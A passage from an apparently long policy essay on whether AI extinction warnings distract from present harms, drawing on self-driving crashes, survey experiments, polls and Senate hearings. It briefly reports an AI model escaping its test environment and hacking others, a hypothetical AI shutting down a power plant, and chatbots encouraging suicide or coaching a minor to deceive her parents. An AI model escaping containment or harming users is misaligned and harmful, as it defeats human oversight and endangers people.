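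Angwin acknowledged that the software might already drive better than people, and said the data to settle the question did not exist. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* discusses a neurosurgeon who later called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and wanted them to spread quickly, because more than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year. Advocates who cite crashes as evidence that AI is dangerous are open to this reply unless they compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers.

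### Crashes as evidence about AI in general

Other writers treated crashes as a reason to worry about AI more broadly. When the pause letter came out, The Autopian's *Somehow Even Elon Musk Thinks AI Development Needs Restraint* welcomed it and listed self-driving cars among the technology industry's dangerous missteps. A car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had just hit a San Francisco bus. Seven months later, Angwin told regulators in a column to stop worrying about extinction, and cited the same collision.

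Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, also drew on self-driving crashes, setting out five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that driving software and large language models work on the same principle, because both make statistical guesses, one about the next steering input and the other about the next word. If so, other uses of AI would fail in ways already seen on the road.

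| Cummings' lesson | Her evidence from the road | Does it carry over to language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Human error moves from the driver to the programmer | Four crashes between 2021 and 2023 that she blames on faulty software | Partly. Developers still make the decisive mistakes, but more often in training than in code |
| Failures are hard to predict | "Phantom braking", in which cars brake hard for no clear reason. NHTSA had 758 such complaints about two Tesla models by May 2022 | Yes. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer |
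| Estimating probabilities is not the same as judgement | A Cruise taxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it expected an oncoming car to make a turn that was physically impossible at its speed | Less than in 2023, because models now cope much better with unfamiliar problems |
| Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it | The Cruise car hit the bus, an articulated one, after working out where its back should be from the size of an ordinary bus | Partly. A model's training goes out of date, but a model with web search can look up new facts |
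| Failures affect whole systems | Twenty Cruise cars lost their connection together and trapped a driver in the jam | Yes. Many organisations depend on the same few models, which can fail for all of them at once |

The second and fifth lessons are the most useful for policy. If developers cannot list a system's failures in advance, a regulator has reason to demand testing before release and reports afterwards. If thousands of copies share one fault, the harm can be far larger than a single crash would suggest. The third lesson is the most dated. Cummings wrote that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information", which is now too strong, though a model may still act on a wrong guess without signalling doubt.

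Shladover disagrees, seeing fundamental differences between software that arranges words and software that drives. He concludes that cars need explicit safety rules built around whatever the machine has learned. This disagreement does not affect most of Cummings' lessons, which require only that both technologies learn from data and encounter situations their makers did not foresee.

None of Cummings's five lessons is about losing control of AI. She dismissed those who claim that machines can already outsmart humans as "Chicken Littles", and called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause. Her article therefore links crashes to AI in general but rejects the link to extinction. Angwin quoted her with approval, so the two writers disagreed less about extinction than about how much people can learn about chatbots from self-driving cars.

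### The Cruise case

In August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise and another company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Within a week, one car had driven into wet concrete at a construction site, according to Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics*.

On 2 October, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which trapped her underneath and dragged her. She was severely injured. On 17 October NHTSA announced that it was investigating Cruise, according to an article by the reporter Sam Biddle quoted in Freethought Blogs' *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2023). Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's permission to run its driverless service.

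The state acted partly because Cruise had failed to give regulators a complete and timely account of what its car did, Shladover writes in Scientific American. An internal review then found serious problems with the company's safety culture and its dealings with officials. Cruise had no chief safety officer, unlike the other leading driverless-taxi companies.

Angwin's column appeared between the crash and the withdrawal. She was right that no government had tested the software beforehand, but regulators could take a whole fleet off the road after an injury without any new law, as they soon did. Their decisions were only as good as their information, though, much of which came from the company.

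On 12 December, the federal regulator NHTSA announced a recall of Tesla cars with Autopilot because the company had not done enough to prevent drivers from misusing the system. Tesla added warnings through a software update, a remedy Shladover thought was far too weak. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

### The wider charge of distraction

Cars were only a small part of the distraction argument. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

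Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender made the charge at greater length that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, but not car crashes. They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscience to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and cited the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies had given President Biden that summer.

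Hanna and Bender also argued that language models cannot reason and that powerful machines going rogue are a fantasy. The first claim has become harder to defend, and the second relies on it. Their list of present harms does not depend on either. Bender was still making the case in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

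Meta's position complicates the idea that extinction talk serves the industry. Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among the prominent people who called existential risk a distraction, and no Meta leader signed the Statement on AI Risk. A large AI company could evidently see an advantage in either position.

In February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, made a similar complaint. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. But the committee wanted something different from Hanna and Bender. It asked ministers to tackle near-term security and social risks while doing more to promote AI, and feared that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors, according to SCL's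 *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, puts support for innovation first among the committee's priorities. People who want tighter regulation and people who want faster growth can therefore both complain of distraction while disagreeing about the remedy.

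### Looking for the lost attention

Few of these critics explained how distraction would work. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is an exception. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is hard to dispute, but attention to extinction could displace subjects unrelated to AI, or it could make people more alert to everything AI does. Only evidence can settle which happened, and several indicators from 2023 are relevant.

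| Indicator | What happened in 2023 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference | Introducing a bill is easy, and few become law |
| Online searches | Interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring's warnings | ChatGPT raised interest in nearly everything about AI |
| Social media | Prominent critics of present-day AI gained followers at least as fast as before | Followers are a poor measure of influence on policy |
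| Grants | In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021 | Foundations take months to decide, so a shift in priorities might show up later |

The search data allow a slightly stronger test, which separates interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a 0.3 fall in searches for copyright and a 0.3 rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, but news stories that cover both subjects often do. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of concern about AI, since people look it up for many other reasons.

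Hanna's institute also kept its Ford Foundation funding. In August 2023, Ford gave it $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

The clearest sign of crowding out was the British summit in November. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of work if those bodies do it.

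The indicators make a large and immediate diversion of attention unlikely, but they cannot rule out a smaller one, and they stop at the end of 2023. They measure attention to AI ethics in general, so they provide little evidence about self-driving cars.

Some people tried to end the argument by proposing measures for both kinds of danger. In the August TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) recommended independent audits of AI labs, noting that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system escaping human control. On 25 October the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing three American policies on present harms and emerging threats. By then at least one leading group concerned with extinction was openly linking the two.

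### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price first replied to *Nature* in July 2023 with *Nature and the Machines*, written with the historian Matthew Connelly. Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Price developed the main argument in *Big bang, low bar*, whose title refers to a rule for managing risk: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

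His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should meet a safety standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Even at that level, exposing eight billion people to the risk once would mean 800 expected deaths. Price concludes that those who want to set the danger aside bear the burden of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to meet it.

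One objection is that this rule could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities leading AI researchers give are far from tiny. He acknowledges that other leading researchers disagree.

Price's argument is effective against Buolamwini's claim that real harms outrank hypothetical ones, and against *Nature*'s advice to stop talking about doomsday. It is less effective against Angwin, because a government that followed his rule would not ignore extinction but would still have to decide how many officials to assign to it and how many to cars. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks a community that studies both kinds of risk would waste less of them. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

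### Why rules for cars were slow

The timing of events is a problem for Angwin's claim about vehicle regulation. In 2016, weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot, Cummings asked a Senate committee to regulate AI in cars. On the day Tesla disclosed Brown's death, Christopher Hart, who led the NTSB, said in a speech about driverless cars that there would be fatal crashes, "that's for sure", according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Despite the warning and the death, Congress still set no safety standard for the software.

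In March 2018, five years before the pause letter, an Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. A New York Times opinion piece that month, *The Bright, Shiny Distraction of Self-Driving Cars*, called the cars themselves a distraction.

Extinction talk therefore cannot explain why the United States had no software test for cars when Angwin wrote. Cummings gives a better explanation by pointing to companies that made exaggerated claims and lobbied, and to transport departments that lacked staff who understood the technology well enough to resist. Both problems existed in 2016, and neither depended on concern about superintelligence.

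The warnings of 2023 may have prolonged the delay, most plausibly in Congress, where a few committees handle many technology bills. To show this, critics would need an example, such as a vehicle-safety bill that lost its hearing to a bill on frontier models. Angwin names no such bill. In 2023, officials at NHTSA and in California, who did have authority over cars, oversaw two Tesla recalls, a federal investigation of Cruise and the removal of Cruise's driverless taxis from the streets.

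## Survey experiments on distraction and persuasion

Much of the 2023 press dispute was about how people react to frightening headlines, which neither side had tested. In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran experiments on this question. Campaigners and pollsters have since tested what kind of warning makes people want something done about AI.

### The Zurich experiments

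Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about the harm AI does to society now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone as similar as possible across the three subjects.

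Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how likely the outcome is within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi measured capability in Study 1. They then realised that the capability question may mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. They used all three measures in Study 3.

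The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, in points on the scale. The P value in brackets is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it for the number of tests because, with 69 hypotheses, three or four would look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
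| Capability, existential risks | +0.28 (<0.01), five-point scale | – | +0.25 (0.01), five-point scale; +0.31 (0.25), ten-point scale |
| Capability, near-term harms | +0.18 (<0.01), five-point scale | – | +0.12 (0.22), five-point scale; +0.14 (0.56), ten-point scale |
| Likelihood, near-term harms | – | +0.36 (0.37), ten-point scale | +0.07 (0.71), ten-point scale |
| Impact, near-term harms | – | −0.42 (0.051), ten-point scale | +0.11 (0.67), ten-point scale |

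People who read about extinction rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it on the five-point scale. Their ratings of near-term harm mostly did not change, though one rose in Study 1.

The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of near-term harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). A plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program may look minor to someone who has just read about human extinction.

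Study 3 repeated the test with 60% more people and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. But half the participants in Study 2 were in Britain, while everyone in Study 3 was in the United States. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about near-term harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Study 3 could therefore have missed an effect that existed only in Britain or only for some harms. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title.

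These results count heavily against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate both dangers as highly serious, while news outlets have limited space to cover them. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from being exposed to a year of news coverage.

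The participants were members of the public, and nobody measured what legislators paid attention to, so the experiments do not test Angwin's 2023 complaint about distracted regulators. No group read a message that linked everyday AI harms to catastrophic risk.

### Making people choose

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk, ran a message test that did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

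They used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. With 18 messages in total, each message appeared an average of about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

Suppose one participant sees a message about jobs on three screens. She picks it as the most compelling on two of them and as neither the most nor the least compelling on the third. The simplest scoring method subtracts the number of "least" picks from the number of "most" picks and divides by the number of appearances, so this message scores 2/3, or +0.67. She also sees a message about extinction on four screens, and picks it as the least compelling on two and the most compelling on one. It scores −1/4, or −0.25. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

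Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people tended to pick those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

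An attack with a weapon of mass destruction, which is a catastrophic risk, scored higher than two themes drawn from ordinary life. Trump voters and the oldest participants responded to it most strongly. The public may therefore find mass death caused by people easier to take seriously than extinction caused by a machine. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had raised the weapons scores.

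The children's messages were also the most consistent, with little difference between the best and the worst of the three. The mental health average would have been about zero without one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could write about extinction, so a better writer might have raised that theme's average too.

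The scores are also limited because they are relative. A message that ranks last among 18 can still persuade people who hear it alone, as most audiences do. The message with the top score won't necessarily lead people to act, either. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues are open about being advocates. They regard extinction as a serious danger and want to raise AI's salience because they think politicians will otherwise follow the technology lobby. Jain (2026) warns in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that interest groups often word questions to suit themselves and withhold results they dislike. Here, the danger that most worries the sponsor scored worst, but the ranking supports the strategy the sponsor was already proposing.

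That strategy is a linked argument in which the proposed policies connect everyday harms to catastrophic risk. Campaigners would first win attention with near-term harms such as chatbot-related suicides, then press for remedies that also apply to catastrophic risk, such as safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into "the environment". They concede that the strategy might stall at age limits for chatbots, or lead opponents to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. The message test supports only the first step, because it measured which themes people prefer and did not test whether concern about children carries over to support for controls on frontier models.

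Trippenbach and colleagues also offer psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three tendencies are well documented elsewhere, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

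A small study at Harvard gives some reason for doubt. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk there in March 2026 on how advanced AI could cause extinction, then took questions and counterarguments from a host. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

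So some people do engage with a message about extinction alone. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on it, and most already rated the risk far higher than AI researchers do. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. It shows a shift among willing listeners, whereas Seismic wanted to reach people who would never have attended.

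### A sequence from present to future harm

The message-research firm Engagious came closer to testing a linked argument. In July and August 2026 it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the script that worked with all four groups had this order:

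1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others.
3. Future problems, meaning people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Government measures, including federal testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

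Engagious had expected to need the first step but not the second, on the theory that speakers who show concern for listeners' present worries are more credible when they raise larger ones. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support the catastrophic warning. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of the Hugging Face incident came out, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of it. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to them.

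This is probably because a real event is better evidence than an executive's opinion, particularly for people who distrust the executive. Unlike losing a job to software, the incident was also the same kind of failure the script warned about.

The design cannot confirm this, because Engagious changed several things at once. In the second script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which gave people a familiar reference, and many began to mention films such as *The Terminator*. It replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanizing, and dropped three executives whom some listeners may have disliked. A few weeks of news had also passed. To isolate the incident's effect, Engagious would have had to play two scripts, identical except for that passage, to groups chosen at random in the same week.

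The firm also did not test whether the order mattered, since no group heard the future dangers first. In its summary, it described the effect of the new script as "sizable" but gave no dial scores or group sizes, so readers cannot judge how much opinion moved.

Participants in the first round also supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This result matters more for deciding whether to link the two dangers, because it suggests that the catastrophic half of the message was unnecessary for winning their agreement. That half might still make people care more or keep their support when an opponent says the rules go too far, but Engagious did not measure either effect.

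Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the opposing side, which participants found weak. But Engagious chose both scripts while looking for a winning safety message, so the comparison is probably biased toward the safety side.

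### Penalties for a suicide and a power cut

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that promotes marriage and family life, published a much larger survey, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Toscano and Stone questioned almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in six states. To test messages, they showed statements by five public figures without saying who had made them.

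| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, then a White House adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
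| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope asked little of anyone, which probably helped his statement. Hawley's result is more revealing because he attacked AI harshly and his statement still did better than any of the three optimistic ones. None of the listed statements warned of a catastrophe, so the test cannot show how such a warning would have compared with a complaint about jobs.

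Another part of the survey did ask about everyday and catastrophic harms together. Toscano and Stone described five things an AI system might do and asked whether the company should face major financial penalties for each. 70% said yes for convincing a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% for giving instructions to a terrorist, and 69% for going rogue and shutting down a power plant, which is close to the disaster O'Dowd had warned about. Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58%) and wrong answers to a student (43%).

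Voters evidently cared much more about how severe the harm was than about whether it had already happened. This is encouraging for advocates who want one liability rule to cover both harms that have happened and harms that have not. The institute's survey and Seismic's test asked for different things, which may explain why children came near the top and existential risk at the bottom in Seismic's results. Respondents in the institute's survey could punish every company on the list, while Seismic's participants had to choose one message over another. A power cut or a terrorist attack is also much easier to imagine than extinction. And because people in the institute's survey judged several cases together, some who had just backed a penalty for a suicide may have backed the next one for consistency.

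The institute also ran an experiment on voting. Each respondent heard about one candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability for AI companies over harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. The other two positions concerned limits on state AI laws and faster permits for data-centre power. Toscano and Stone did not test a promise to prevent a catastrophe, either alone or combined with a promise to protect children.

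The institute had campaigned against federal pre-emption of state AI laws, so it had a stake in the results. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions neutrally, and point out that several respondents accused them of favouring the AI industry. Those accusations are only partly reassuring, since people who hate AI may see bias in a neutral question.

### Worry without priority

All these studies measured agreement, preference or worry at the moment someone asked. They did not measure salience, and polls from 2026 show that it can differ widely from those responses. The table draws on Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll by the online magazine The Argument.

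| Poll | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | It is extremely or very urgent for government to address AI regulation | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% |
| The Argument, May to June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Argument, May to June | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |

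The first two questions raise the subject of AI and ask how much it matters. Few people will tell a pollster that a serious risk deserves no action. In the last question, voters weigh AI against all their other concerns, and almost none give it priority.

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 6% of all voters. The 7% is approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether someone treated it as a voting issue.

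Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls understated how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Alternatively, some people may give pollsters a dramatic answer they don't really believe. Others may believe it but see no difference between the candidates on AI, so ranking the issue first would not help them choose. Each explanation suggests a different remedy for campaigners, but the poll does not show which is correct.

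Limited evidence suggests that incidents of near-term harm can raise interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the British summit, then rose in late August 2025 when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of what voters care about, and they follow the news on any subject. Still, the extinction warnings also received heavy coverage and produced no similar rise.

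Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. An advocate can therefore find majorities for incompatible positions by choosing what to compare them with.

### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

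News coverage of AI risk rose suddenly in September 2026, after public warnings from industry figures and reports of rogue AI agents. By mid-month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and similar articles were reporting that majorities saw some chance of catastrophe. The difference between that 63% and The Argument's 27% doesn't show that fear more than doubled, because thinking that something could happen is not the same as thinking it likely. Measuring a change would require asking the same question more than once.

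When YouGov repeated a question from 2023, the answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A message that ties unsafe chatbots to extinction might therefore now gain support among liberals but not conservatives, much as the executives' warnings did in the first Engagious round. The political gap was smaller on a differently worded question in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, where 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that Congress should ensure that someone deals with the risk of losing control.

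Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll also repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, about the same share as six months earlier.

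This is a rough real-world check on the distraction hypothesis. Between March and late September, warnings about human survival became much louder, but pessimism about AI in daily life did not fall. One everyday worry even rose in Gallup's polling. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Neither poll had a comparison group that missed the news, so everyday concern might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. But these numbers show no sign of a large diversion of public concern, which should have left some trace.

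When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This agrees with Seismic's finding that weapons of mass destruction make a more compelling message than existential risk. It also suggests that advocates describing a catastrophe have to decide who or what causes it, since audiences react differently to a terrorist and a machine.

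EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey from 8 to 12 October in which 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar order in Gallup's October survey, with the economy, health care and Iran at the top.

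A third of the public is a sizeable share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections. But it does not show that salience rose from the 6% The Argument found in June, because AP-NORC's respondents could name many issues and The Argument's could name only two. Neither October poll repeated The Argument's question. Near-term AI issues had some electoral weight of their own by then, as 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

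Support for regulation seems to depend little on either kind of news. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling firm Change Research, in March 2025 and April 2026. In both, a majority preferred strict rules even if they made America less competitive. This evidence suggests that advocates of linking, who hope to widen support for regulation, already had wide support before the autumn but lacked people whose votes would depend on the issue.

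### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared a message linking near-term harm to catastrophe with messages about each alone. That would require randomly assigning people to four groups, which would read about near-term harm, catastrophe, both or neither. The results in the last column of this table are invented to show how to read such an experiment.

| Group | What people read | Invented share backing compulsory safety tests |
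|---|---|---|
| Neither | A neutral text | 50% |
| Near-term harm alone | A chatbot's harm to a teenager | 60% |
| Catastrophe alone | Loss of control of a frontier model | 54% |
| Both | The two joined in one argument | 62% |

With these numbers, each message works by itself. The near-term harm message adds ten points and the catastrophe message adds four. If the two effects simply added up, the linked message would reach 64%, but it reaches 62%, so the effects overlap a little. For an advocate, it matters more that the linked message does slightly better than the 60% that near-term harm wins alone, so the prediction that linking widens support holds. If the linked message had reached only 55%, mentioning catastrophe would have driven away people whom the chatbot story had persuaded.

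The researchers would also test distraction by asking people in every group how much they want done about chatbots that harm children. If people who read only about catastrophe wanted less done than people who read the neutral text, that would support the distraction hypothesis, which the Zurich research did not support. The researchers would also ask people to rank AI against the cost of living and health care, to see whether any message makes AI a higher priority. A month later, they would survey people again and give them a chance to write to a real representative, to see whether the effect lasts and whether anyone acts on it.

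The texts would need to be equally long, or the linked message might be more persuasive merely because it contains more. Half of the "both" group should read about the catastrophe first, because Engagious assumed that present harm has to come first and did not test this. Separate results for liberals and conservatives would also matter, because their views on extinction are now so far apart.

None of this would be especially expensive. Hoes and Gilardi already had three of the four groups, including a control group that read no headlines, and they asked about support for AI policies in Study 2. Their fourth group read about the benefits of AI. If it had read a mixture of extinction and near-term headlines instead, they would have run most of the missing experiment. With 10,800 people divided equally among four groups, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference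 of four percentage points in support for a policy. They would probably miss the invented two-point gain in the table, which would take about four times as many people to detect.

The same method would be much less informative about legislators. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if all of them took part, each group would have about 134 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

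## Senate hearings from 2023 to 2026

Experiments provide little evidence about legislators, but Senate transcripts and bills provide some. Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held a series of hearings on AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In three of these hearings, senators and witnesses repeatedly moved between near-term harm and catastrophic risk. Two later Senate hearings, one on chatbots and teenagers and one on self-driving cars, dealt mainly with near-term harm.

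### A question about extinction becomes a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches.

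The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how quickly the hearing moved past the subject of extinction. Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus later said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" and that things could go "quite wrong".

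Sam Altman did not mention extinction, although he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on it two weeks later. Blumenthal had moved from existential risk to unemployment, and only another witness objected. Evidently, people can drop the catastrophic half of a linked argument without arguing against it, because the other half is easier to discuss.

Marcus also described two near-term harms. One chatbot seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, after asking them why they had not done it earlier. Another, which millions of children could use, had coached someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. Senators heard about both dangers more than two years before bereaved parents testified.

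### Out-of-control AI as what holds attention

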